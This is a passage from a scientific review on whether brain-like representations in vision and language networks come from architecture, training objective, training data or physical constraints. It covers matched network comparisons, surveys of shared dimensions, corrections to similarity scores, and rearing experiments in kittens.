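Comparing two networks does not isolate the effect of one factor if a second factor also differs. Suppose a transformer, a network in which every patch of an image can draw on every other patch, predicts activity in the visual cortex better than a convolutional network does, but also learned from a hundred times as many photographs. Either the architecture or the training data could explain the difference in score. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) write in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3* that most earlier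 studies had this problem because they used ready-made networks that differed in all three factors at once. They give a 2021 comparison by Colin Conwell and colleagues as an example.

Changing the training images usually changes the task as well. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compared versions of one convolutional network, ResNet-50, trained on photographs of objects, scenes or faces. The versions trained on varied photographs predicted responses in brain areas specialised for faces, bodies and places better than the version trained only on faces. Varied images may therefore help, but the face network was also trained on a different task, telling people apart.

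### Changing the objective

One way to vary the objective alone is to train a network on the same photographs with and without their labels. Konkle and Alvarez (2022) did this with AlexNet in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*. One version learned to name the object in each photograph. The other used a contrastive objective without labels. It learned to respond similarly to five altered copies of each photograph (cropped, rescaled or recoloured), and differently from how it had responded to the last 4,096 images.

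Training with labels greatly improved recognition. When Konkle and Alvarez classified new photographs by their nearest neighbours in the network's activity, the contrastive version was right 37% of the time, the labelled version 59%, and an untrained network 3.5%. But the contrastive version matched human brain responses as well as the labelled one, both in early visual areas and in two later stages. Its match was better or not significantly different in 56 of 60 comparisons, and after correcting for the number of tests, the labelled version was never significantly better. Konkle and Alvarez also report that newer contrastive networks, which recognise objects more accurately, matched brain responses no better.

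The choice of objective can still matter. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, compared five networks with the same eight-layer design. They measured the brain responses of 15 people to 118 photographs and compared the similarity matrices of these responses with those of the networks. The table compares each network with one that learned 683 everyday object categories.

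| Network | Primary visual cortex | Inferior temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Better | Worse |
| Learned to name scenes | Similar or weaker | Similar or weaker |
| Object photographs with random labels | Worse | Worse |
| Images of noise with random labels | Worse | Worse |

The third row changes only the labels. With 683 categories assigned at random, two photographs of buses will almost never share a label, so training makes the model represent differently images that the brain treats as alike. Exposure to photographs was therefore not enough for the best match. The contrastive objective needs no labels, but it rewards similar activity for different views of one object.

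Contrastive training also alters the images, so a better match to the brain could come from the alterations. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* tested this by training AlexNet on labelled photographs with the same cropping, recolouring and flipping that the contrastive version used. The alterations alone did not improve the match to mouse visual areas, so the contrastive objective itself seems to have made the difference. In Konkle and Alvarez's human data, however, the contrastive and supervised objectives did equally well.

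### What the fitted map can hide

Most of these studies reweight the network's units with a fitted map before computing the score, which can make different networks look alike. For example, four images might differ in two features, each either present or absent, that the brain weights equally. A network that encodes the first feature at three times the strength of the second has a different similarity matrix, and its squared distances between images correlate with the brain's at only 0.59. Dividing the first feature by three raises the correlation to 1.

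*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* separated the effects of training and fitting by testing nine network designs with and without each. After both, all nine predicted the inferior temporal cortex about equally well. This suggests that the networks contain the features the brain uses, but gives little evidence about whether those features are as prominent in the networks as in the brain.

Fitting can also magnify weak signals. Konkle and Alvarez found that their untrained networks were competitive with trained ones in early visual areas, even though the untrained networks predicted distances between images that were close to zero. The tiny differences agreed with the brain data, and the fit amplified them.

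### Size and image type in DINOv3

Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch, varying network size and the type of training images separately. DINOv3 is a vision transformer that learns by making its outputs agree for different crops of the same image. This objective needs no labels, so it can apply to any collection of images.

They compared the networks with two sets of brain recordings. The first used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, in eight people who each saw up to 10,000 everyday scenes. The second used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields with fine timing, in four people who saw 22,500 photographs of objects. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they fitted a linear map to predict its response from the network's activity, then correlated the predictions with the measured responses. The score is the average correlation.

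Four versions differed only in size. All of them learned from the same 1.7 billion images.

| Version | Adjustable connections | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The Giant version has about 52 times as many connections as the Small one and scores 11% higher. Each step up in size roughly quadrupled the connections, but the gains shrank from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002. The gains were mainly in later regions such as the prefrontal cortex. In the two earliest visual areas, only the smallest networks differed significantly.

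Training mattered much more than size. The score of the full model, which has 7 billion connections, rose from 0.03 to 0.09 with training. These averages are low partly because they include many voxels that are hard to predict, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. It reached this halfway point sooner for early visual areas than for prefrontal areas, and the correlation between a region's halfway point and its distance from the primary visual cortex was 0.91. The regions that the network matched last were also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood.

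To vary the images, Raugel and colleagues trained the Large version three times on 10 million images, for the same number of steps. One network saw everyday images (from the web, street views and a standard collection of object photographs), another saw satellite images, and the third saw fluorescence microscope images of cells. Training raised the score with every type of image, and all three networks partially matched early visual areas. The everyday images gave the best match in every region studied, including the primary visual cortex. A preprint of the study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), had reported this advantage only for most regions.

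The partial match in early areas fits the findings on edge detectors. Images of coastlines and cell walls also contain edges, so a network can learn useful early features from almost any structured image. The match in later areas seems to depend more on training, since the network needed many more images to achieve it.

### What the advantage of everyday images means

The three networks had the same architecture, objective and number of images, so the difference between them must come from the type of image or from chance variation between training runs. Raugel and colleagues list one network of each type, so the size of that chance variation is unknown. The comparison also does not show how the images had their effect.

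Participants viewed everyday photographs in the scanner. A network trained on images of cells had no similar images in its training data, and its activity may distinguish the photographs poorly for that reason alone. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that the network trained on everyday photographs may have predicted brain responses best because its training images resembled the test images. They suggest recording from people viewing other kinds of images. If the network trained on satellite images best predicted brain responses to satellite images, familiarity with the test images would be the better explanation. If the network trained on everyday photographs still predicted those responses best, its training images would have shaped its representations more generally.

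They also cannot show whether everyday images had an advantage because of low-level properties, such as typical colours and textures, or because they contained familiar objects. According to the preprint, the web images came from public Instagram posts. People choose what to post and where to point the camera, so these images also reflect human interests and differ from what reaches a retina during an ordinary day.

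Raugel and colleagues describe size, training and image type as interacting. Their data can show that size and image type each interact with the amount of training. But they varied size only with everyday images and image type only at the Large size, so their eight networks can't show whether training on cell images would reduce similarity to the brain more in a Small network than in a Giant one.

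The larger networks were slightly more brain-like, which counts against the simplest version of the constraint explanation. But a larger network also gives the fitted map more units to combine, which could raise the score without making the representation more similar. Trained versions of seven other vision models of varied design also scored higher than untrained ones. Raugel and colleagues did not retrain those models on other images.

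### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has had no contact with the environment, so any resemblance to a brain must come from its design or from the fitted map. Cichy and colleagues' untrained network matched the primary visual cortex better than their trained one. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* also found that convolutional networks with random weights can predict early areas if they are complex enough. Konkle and Alvarez found that untrained networks were competitive with trained ones in early areas but clearly worse in the latest stage. Part of the untrained networks' performance came from a design component that rescales activity within groups of filters.

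Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) tested which architectural features let networks with little or no training predict brain recordings from monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks became good predictors when they combined pooling, which merges neighbouring positions, with a large increase in the number of channels. Similar changes did little for other kinds of network. In a commentary on the study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude that structure alone can help to explain the match between networks and brains.

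The environment also influences these results in two ways, so they do not clearly favour constraints. First, engineers designed convolutional layers to apply the same filter across the whole image because an object can appear anywhere in a scene. The architecture therefore already reflects a regularity of the world. Second, the fitted map learns from brain responses to natural photographs, and it can find combinations of thousands of random channels that predict those responses. The same problem applies to animals, because their architecture evolved in a particular environment.

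*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional designs that, with random weights, matched the brain better than trained classifiers did on both linear prediction and similarity matrices. Because the search selected designs for their brain scores, the architectures already contained information about brains. The result shows that a network with random weights can match the brain well, but not that it would if its design had been chosen for another reason.

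### Changing the learning rule

Networks can also differ in how they learn. Local learning adjusts each part of a network using only the errors computed there, which is more plausible for a brain than back-propagation. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) built a network in which each level encodes the activity of the level below and predicts its own next input. They made six versions with the same basic architecture and trained five of them on videos. They then reweighted the networks' features and compared their similarity matrices with functional MRI responses to 515 photographs in seven visual regions. An alternative analysis based on the best single layer gave similar results.

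In the main version, each level learned only from its own prediction errors. Two versions used back-propagation. One of these had the same errors at every level but let signals pass between levels. Two more versions learned locally and also subtracted each prediction from the input, as classic predictive coding proposes. The table gives the number of significant differences between these networks and two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt.

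| Versions | Comparisons | Better than the standard networks | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Back-propagation (two versions) | 28 | 16 | 2 |
| Local learning with subtraction (two versions) | 28 | 2 | 21 |

The local and back-propagation versions did about equally well, winning 50% and 57% of their comparisons. The resemblance appeared with or without the restriction on the learning rule. The restriction did affect the feedback units. In three of the seven regions, those of the local version explained more additional variance than those of the back-propagation version.

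The standard networks are less useful as controls because they learned to label objects in still photographs rather than to make predictions from videos. PredNet, an older network inspired by predictive coding, is a better control because it has nearly the same number of connections and Gütlin and colleagues trained it on the same videos. All five trained versions matched the brain better than PredNet in every region, and the untrained version did about as well as PredNet.

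Subtraction matters for the argument about energy because the networks that Ali and colleagues trained to save energy learned to cancel predictable input. When Gütlin and colleagues built this subtraction into their networks, the match to early visual cortex stayed good, but the match to higher areas dropped sharply. They suggest that subtraction removes information that later levels need, and that the cortex may scale or gate its input instead. Subtraction may not account for the whole drop, because the two subtracting versions also stopped training much earlier than the others, and one of them was trained with a different loss and without altered images.

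### Altered ears and altered sounds

Few studies change both a network's physical constraints and its environment. A study of pitch did so with simulated ears. Pitch depends mainly on a sound's fundamental frequency, the rate at which its waveform repeats. A voice at 200 Hz also contains energy at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. Its waveform repeats every 5 milliseconds, while that of a note 1% higher repeats every 4.95 milliseconds. Auditory nerve fibres can carry this timing because they tend to fire at a particular point in each cycle, but they cannot do so when the vibration is too fast.

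People are worse at telling high tones apart than low ones, and hearing researchers have usually attributed this to a limit in the auditory nerve. The review *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch* describes another possible cause, that people have less experience of high pure tones and less use for them. Either cause would produce the same errors, and researchers can't separate the two by changing a child's cochlea while keeping the child's experience of sound the same.

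Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics in pitch perception*, trained artificial neural networks to report the fundamental frequency of over 2 million short clips of speech and music in background noise. An established computer model of the cochlea and auditory nerve supplied the networks' input. The best networks reproduced many features of human pitch judgements. The researchers then trained new networks with altered cochlear models or altered sets of sounds. Human-like judgements appeared only when the simulated ear preserved fine timing and the training sounds were natural.

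These networks resembled people only when they had both a human-like ear and natural sounds. This is stronger evidence about cause than a high score from a single network, because the researchers controlled the ear and the sounds independently. But the change to the ear that mattered made its timing worse, so a limit tighter than the human one made the networks less human-like. The result therefore shows that a natural environment shapes a system only through what its sensors let in, and doesn't support the idea that tightening a limit brings a network closer to people. The researchers also compared the networks with people's judgements, and two systems can make the same judgements with different internal activity.

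### What "architecture" leaves out

In the image studies, "architecture" mostly means the number of connections or the type of layer. A few researchers use the word for something closer to anatomy. For example, Shi, Tripp and colleagues (2022) based the structure of *MouseNet*, a convolutional network, on measurements of the mouse brain, including the connections between visual areas and the number of neurons in each. None of the large comparisons above varies energy use, wire length or internal noise. Ordinary transformers and convolutional networks differ in many ways, but neither design penalizes activity or connections between distant units.

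The claim that data matter most therefore applies only to networks without the brain's physical limits. Among these, a 52-fold increase in size changed the score by 0.011, while switching from everyday photographs to microscope images of cells or to satellite images lowered it in every region. The ranking also depends on how much each factor was changed. Microscope images are about as far from human experience as structured images can be, and an equally drastic change to the architecture might have had a larger effect. Removing learning altogether had a very large effect.

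A study that compares only networks without an energy limit cannot show whether adding one would raise their scores, and the same is true of any other factor it does not vary. The scores do leave room for improvement. For Konkle and Alvarez's set of 72 everyday objects, the contrastive network accounted for 32% of the explainable variation in the latest visual stage, and the network trained with labels accounted for 28%. Energy limits, wiring limits or noise might account for the rest, but so might richer training data or a better objective.

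Scoring by linear prediction also makes a study better at detecting effects of data than effects of constraints. A fitted linear map can undo much of what physical limits may do to the strength of each feature, but it cannot supply a feature that the network never learned from its training data. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) reports that networks of very different design share a small set of brain-like dimensions, but those networks also had no energy or wiring costs that could distinguish them.

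Researchers could add the missing factor, an energy constraint, to Raugel and colleagues' design by training the Large network on each of the three image collections, with and without a penalty on preactivation. They could then score all six networks by linear prediction and by similarity matrices. If the penalty raised the similarity-matrix scores for everyday images but left linear prediction unchanged, that would mean the environment determines which features a network learns and the energy constraint affects how strongly it expresses them. If the penalty changed neither score, the case for training data as the main cause would be much stronger than it is now.

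## Surveys of what many different models have in common

A survey examines many networks that differ in several ways to find what they have in common, whereas a matched comparison tests the effect of changing one factor. If a feature appears in networks with every architecture and objective in the survey, it does not depend on any particular architecture or objective, and its cause is probably something all the networks share. That may be the statistics of the environment, but the networks share other things too.

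### Universal dimensions

Chen and Bonner scored more than 200,000 dimensions of image networks on universality and brain similarity. Each dimension is a principal component of the activity in one layer. To measure universality, they used a fitted linear map to predict a dimension's values from another network's activity, then correlated the predictions with the true values on photographs left out of the fit. A dimension's universality is the median correlation across all the other networks in the group, so it is high when most of them can predict the dimension well. To measure brain similarity, they made the same kind of prediction from the functional MRI responses of eight people who had all viewed the same 872 photographs, and averaged the correlations across people.

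| Group | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | The same, with component rank held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of one network with different random starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures trained on one task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| One architecture trained on 9 tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained networks | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

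The last column shows the correlations with the components' strength rank held constant, because the strongest components of a network's activity also tend to be the most universal. This control cut the correlations roughly in half.

The untrained networks had the highest correlation, but a rank correlation measures only whether two scores rise together, not by how much. Their most universal dimensions were much less brain-like than those of the trained networks. Natural photographs produce some common patterns, mostly broad gradients of brightness, in any stack of random filters, so image statistics can make networks agree without learning, but the more brain-like dimensions required training.

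Most dimensions of the trained networks scored near zero on both measures, and hardly any were brain-like without also being universal. Chen and Bonner suggest that the near-zero dimensions are remnants of the random starting weights or solutions specific to one network. These dimensions also fit the prediction that a network without an energy limit will keep distinctions that a brain drops.

The universal dimensions account for most of the resemblance that similarity matrices detect. When Chen and Bonner kept only the ten or five most universal dimensions of a network, its match to the visual cortex hardly fell, and in all three trained groups it improved slightly. These dimensions capture more than edges and colours. In the last layer before the output, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports. Their similarity matrix correlated at 0.37 with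 one computed from captions of the photographs, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

How universal a dimension is depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would share a highly universal dimension that had little to do with the brain.

### What 162 vision models share

A larger survey covers more kinds of model but only one layer of each. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, took the last layer before the output in 162 models and computed how similarly it represented each pair of 22,248 object photographs. They then approximated each model's similarity matrix with 50 non-negative dimensions, giving 8,100 in total. Each dimension is a list of weights, one for how strongly each photograph expresses it. To score a dimension, they paired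 it with its counterpart in each other model, measured how well the two lists agreed, averaged the results and corrected for chance agreement.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the same model typically scored 0.84, so even the most universal dimension matched other models much less closely than it would have matched another run of its own model.

People who looked at the photographs with the highest weights on each dimension could rarely say what the least universal dimensions represented, labelling 78% of them as neither semantic nor visual, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions as semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual. About 78% of the variation in weights was between object categories in the top tenth of dimensions by universality, whereas about 71% was within categories in the bottom tenth.

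Mahner and colleagues then compared subsets of models that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Models | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, with the same photographs and labels | 64 | Not significant, about 7% of the variation |
| Task, with the same architecture and images | 23 | Significant, about 60% of the variation |
| Contrastive or other label-free objective | 10 | Contrastive higher, not significant after correction |
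| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 | Not significant, about 38% of the variation |
| Smaller or larger version of one photograph collection | 12 | None detected |
| Seven web collections of captioned images | 7 | Models varied less than seven random ones would |

The Taskonomy networks share one design and learned different visual tasks from the same images. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional image tasks, such as removing noise, had the least universal. All of them had low universality compared with the other models in the survey. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the narrow tasks, but the networks also learned from an image collection specific to Taskonomy, which could be part of the reason.

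The nonsignificant results are only limited evidence against an effect. The 95% interval for architecture runs from slightly below zero to 29% of the variation, and an effect of 38% among nine models is large but very uncertain. The comparisons of training data used only large collections of ordinary photographs. They show that training on one such collection works much like training on another, but not what a model trained on a different kind of image would share with the rest.

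Universality was almost uncorrelated with a network's number of connections (0.08) and with its accuracy on a standard recognition test (−0.04). Huh and colleagues expected larger and more capable networks to agree more, but this survey does not show that.

Models with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models). Part of this correlation could come from groups of models that are poor in every respect, such as the Taskonomy family. Mahner and colleagues also compared dimensions within each model, which avoids this problem. They split each model's dimensions at the median, and the more universal half predicted the monkey recordings significantly better than the other half. It also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (42% correct against 37%, with 33%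 expected from guessing).

### Sentences, captions and the visual cortex

Varying the inputs is another way to test whether agreement among models goes with resemblance to brains. Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for sentences and images on which models agreed closely and others on which they did not. The models matched brain responses better on the high-agreement sets, in both language and vision. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that networks resemble brains because both converge on the same representations. But choosing inputs does not change how either system formed, so the experiment shows that the two kinds of agreement occur together but not what causes them.

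Language models allow a more surprising comparison, because they can learn from text alone, without images. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used photographs that each came with one-sentence descriptions by five people. They ran the descriptions through a language model and averaged the embeddings (the lists of numbers by which the model encodes a text) for each photograph. The similarity matrix of these embeddings correlated with that of brain responses to the photographs across the higher visual areas, and a fitted linear map from the embeddings also predicted the responses.

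Embeddings of the whole caption gave a better match than embeddings of a list of the objects in the scene or averaged embeddings of the caption's individual words. Grammar seems to have contributed little, since scrambling the word order still left a correlation of 0.91 with the original embeddings.

Doerig and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to produce the caption embedding from the photograph, and trained identical networks to produce object labels from the same photographs. The networks trained on embeddings matched higher visual areas better than those trained on labels. The training target caused this improvement, because nothing else differed between the two sets. The networks trained on embeddings also did better than 13 established vision models in nearly every comparison, although they had learned from only 48,000 photographs and the others from more than a million.

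This is weaker evidence than it first appears that photographs and sentences both reflect one world, because the language model received a caption written by someone who had looked at the photograph and decided what was worth mentioning. The caption already contains the result of human vision, so part of the match is between one person's brain and another's. The language model had also been trained further, on captions from the same collection, to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same scene. The people in the scanner had to remember the photographs, so they may have been silently describing them to themselves, which Doerig and colleagues cannot rule out.

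### Chance similarity in large networks

Claims that models converge as they grow depend on similarity scores that can be compared across model sizes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common scores rise with model size even when the networks' representations are unrelated.

One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used score between 0 and 1, compares two networks' similarities over all pairs of inputs at once. Suppose two layers have d units each, and every unit responds to n images with independent random values of equal variance. The expected score is then about

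d / (n + d)

With 1,024 images, two unrelated layers score about 0.2 if each has 256 units and about 0.8 if each has 4,096. Units in real networks have unequal variances and are correlated, which lowers this baseline, but it still grows with width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best score. A deeper network has more pairs to compare, so its best score tends to be higher by chance. For example, if the scores of unrelated pairs were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 10 would average about 0.13 and the best of 1,000 about 0.16.

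Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair each image with the wrong text at random, recompute the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed. A raw score above it becomes

(raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

and anything below it becomes zero. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 is therefore worth 0.25.

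Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison between vision and language models that Huh and colleagues had based much of their case on, using 204 pairs of models and 1,024 pairs of images and texts. The correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after. Some association remains, but Gröger and colleagues see no systematic increase in alignment with model size.

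For another kind of score, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after correction. For each input, this score finds the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. The expected overlap for unrelated models is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever their width. Huh and colleagues used a score of this type when they reported an agreement of 0.16 between vision and language models, so that agreement is small but well above chance.

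More capable models agree more on which inputs are close neighbours, but there is little evidence that they agree more on the distances between inputs. One would expect this pattern if a shared world determined which things belong together and something particular to each system determined the rest of the arrangement. Gröger and colleagues leave the cause open, and none of their models had a physical constraint that the others lacked.

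This problem is less likely to affect the surveys of universal dimensions. Chen and Bonner tested their predictions on photographs left out of the fit, on which an unrelated network should score about zero. They found the same pattern when they matched dimensions one to one. Mahner and colleagues used 50 dimensions for every model and corrected against shuffled images.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 functional MRI studies, several of which report that larger language models predict brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence supports convergence, though they don't attribute it to size alone. In another study, a model trained on 100 million words, roughly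 what a child might hear, came close to the best match with brain activity, and training on billions more words improved the match little.

### Strong features and weak ones

Shuffling corrects for chance agreement but not for real agreement on only a few features, which can produce a high score if those features are strong. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on two classifications of the same 32 binary inputs. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned both reliably, but in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

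A similarity matrix magnifies differences in variance between features. If two features are each on for half of the inputs and one has a tenth of the other's variance, the weaker one contributes only a hundredth as much to the variation in squared distances across pairs of inputs. For example, if two networks each have one such feature with 50% of the variance and ten with 5% each, and they share the strong feature while the other ten are unrelated, their squared distances still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or 0.91.

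Lampinen and colleagues report this kind of error in trained networks. Compared using similarity matrices, a network that had learned both an easy and a hard classification looked very much like one that had learned only the easy one, and very different from one that had learned only the hard one. Networks that had learned the same hard classifications could even be less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier ones.

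They trace the imbalance to two causes. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first end up stronger. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, so the activity representing it is spread more thinly and differs between networks.

The similarity that researchers keep finding between systems has two possible explanations. The systems may agree mainly on their easiest features, which dominate every similarity score, or constraints on learning may steer different systems towards similar solutions. Chen and Bonner found that five dimensions preserve a network's similarity to the brain, and these dimensions tend to be strong components, which fits the first explanation. Controlling for component rank only partly rules out the first explanation.

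Unlike Chen and Bonner, Mahner and colleagues found that universal dimensions were not simply the strongest. Removing a universal dimension harmed the reconstruction of a model's similarity matrix no more than removing a model-specific one. The surveys probably differ because Chen and Bonner kept every component, including thousands of very weak ones, whereas Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 per model. Functional MRI also favours strong signals, and neither survey can detect a feature that is important but weak.

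### Models that predict what happens next

Most of this work concerns networks that process one image or text at a time. A world model instead learns to predict the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such models on five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and pushing an object. The models' predictors shared the same basic design, but each received its input from a different image network with fixed weights. Li and colleagues then compared the predictors' activity using the nearest-neighbour method.

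At first, training made most predictors less alike than the image networks that fed them. Between the first and tenth passes through the data, their similarity often rose again. It rose most clearly for the predictors fed by two transformers, one trained to match images with text and the other to fill in missing parts of images. The predictor fed by a convolutional network did not come to resemble the others, although it was trained on the same environments with the same objective.

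The predictor with the convolutional input planned badly on several tasks, which may explain some of its low similarity to the reference network. In the maze, however, it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more than the predictors fed by the three larger versions of the reference network (72% to 74%), and it was still the least similar to the reference. So a shared environment and objective did not make up for a different front end, at least within the training time that Li and colleagues allowed. With longer training, the predictors kept roughly the same order of similarity, and similarity did not rise steadily.

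Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters between them. The joined models succeeded 72% to 90% of the time in the maze, but only 0% to 64% of the time on a harder navigation task, where those whose first layers came from the weakest planner failed almost completely. Models with similar neighbourhoods therefore had interchangeable parts only in some cases. All the image networks had already learned from photographs, so the models did not begin with independent experience of the world.

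### What the models share besides the world

A survey can rule out only causes that varied among its models. The models in these surveys differed a good deal in architecture and objective but much less in their inputs. Almost all the inputs were photographs that people took and put online, often with labels or captions that people wrote, so the networks learned partly about the world and partly about what people attend to.

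Training on human-written text makes it harder to separate the effects of physical constraints from those of environment statistics, because human attention and language are products of a brain with limits. A caption mentions only the few things its writer noticed or cared about. If physical constraints shape what people notice, models could acquire some of the effects of those constraints from the data, even though no engineer imposed them.

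Human-written captions can explain only part of what the models share, because universal dimensions also predicted macaque visual cortex better than model-specific dimensions did. Some of what the models share must therefore match something that people and monkeys have in common, which could be the visual world or a similar primate brain.

Testing networks trained on different photographs helps only a little, because they all learn from photographs. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared networks of one design trained on objects, complex scenes, faces or places, and found that they still shared their most brain-like dimensions. Guth and Ménard report in *On the universality of neural codes in vision* that networks trained on different image collections even have similar statistics in their weights. The experiment with satellite and microscope images went beyond such photographs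 and found a worse match to the brain.

Nearly all of the networks also learn by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts weights to reduce error, and they have finite width. A shared preference for simple features could make their representations similar whatever data they learned from. It would explain their similarity to brains only if brains have a similar preference, which they may have if simple features also take less energy or fewer neurons to represent. The 2025 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) held a session on whether the features that networks do not share must also be unlike the brain's.

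None of the surveyed networks was penalized for energy use or wiring, so such penalties are not necessary for the universal dimensions. The surveys provide less evidence about the rest of the brain's representation. Chen and Bonner predicted network dimensions from brain activity, so a feature present in the brain but absent from every network would not appear in their results. If the brain's physical limits produce features that the networks lack, this method would miss them.

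## Animals with an altered environment or energy supply

Unlike the surveyed networks, living brains have to save energy and wiring. Experimenters can change what an animal sees or how much it eats while leaving its other constraints in place, which is the closest they can come to changing p or λ separately in a real brain. But evolution has already shaped the animal's cortex, and a few weeks of unusual input or scarce food can only adjust it. A large effect shows that a factor can shape a representation, but the factor may have shaped it over many generations even if the experiment finds only a small effect.

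### Kittens that saw only stripes

In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported raising two kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a cylinder painted with black and white stripes at one angle. According to *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning* (Blakemore and Mitchell, 1973), after almost 300 hours of seeing the stripes in their first five months, the kittens had no cells in the primary visual cortex that responded to the perpendicular angle. Almost all their cells preferred angles within 45 degrees of the stripes, whereas a normal cat's cells cover all angles equally.

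Later studies disagreed. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) reviews early reports that range from a complete loss of cells for the unseen angle to no effect at all, and suggests biased sampling as one possible reason. Cells that prefer the same angle lie in columns through the depth of the cortex, so an electrode that goes straight down may repeatedly record cells with the same preference.

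Stryker, Sherk and colleagues (1978), in *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex*, raised nine cats that saw only horizontal or vertical lines inside opaque goggles. To guard against bias, they moved the electrode at a slant, tested cells at regular intervals and recorded without knowing which lines each cat had seen. In cats whose two eyes had seen the same angle, far fewer cells than normal were selective for any angle, and those that were tended to prefer the angle the cat had seen.

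Stripes could produce this bias by maintaining the preferences cells are born with or by instructing cells to adopt new ones. Suppose 25 of every 100 cells initially prefer each of four angles, and the animal sees only vertical lines. Under maintenance alone, the 25 vertical cells stay selective and the other 75 lose their selectivity. Under instruction, many of the 75 switch to vertical. Every remaining selective cell prefers vertical in both cases, so researchers have to count the unselective cells to tell the two apart. The 1978 results fit maintenance, although they do not exclude some instruction. Under maintenance, the environment explains which edge detectors survive but not why the cortex has edge detectors in the first place.

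Optical imaging reduces the sampling problem because it maps responses across the surface of the cortex. A 1999 study found that the cortex of stripe-reared kittens still responded to every angle, but up to twice as much of its area responded best to the experienced angle as to the perpendicular one. Some neurons had shifted their preferred angle, which is evidence of instruction.

Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009), in *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, found larger effects in kittens that continuously wore goggles whose lenses stretched the image along one direction. After two weeks of goggles in the first month of life, nearly the whole map in some kittens preferred the experienced angle. When the goggles went on after about day 50, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. Blocking a type of receptor that helps synapses strengthen nearly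 abolished the effect in younger kittens. The same change in p can therefore have a very large effect or almost none, depending on the animal's age, which a normative model's formula does not include.

In *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*, experience with one angle also made cells that preferred that angle more sharply tuned and cells that preferred other angles less sharply tuned. Efficient coding predicts a similar effect in the fly, whose response curve is steepest at the most common contrasts.

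Some of the selectivity in a kitten's visual cortex, however, arises without patterned vision. Blakemore and Van Sluyters (1975), in *Innate and environmental factors in the development of the kitten's visual cortex*, recorded 771 cells in 25 kittens. Most cells in kittens without patterned vision had little or no preference for an angle, but some were selective, especially before three weeks of age. Hunt and colleagues point out that the retina produces waves of spontaneous activity before the eyes open, and that these waves share some statistics with natural images. Part of the cortex's early input therefore comes from the animal's own body, which evolution shaped.

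### Predicting altered cells from altered input

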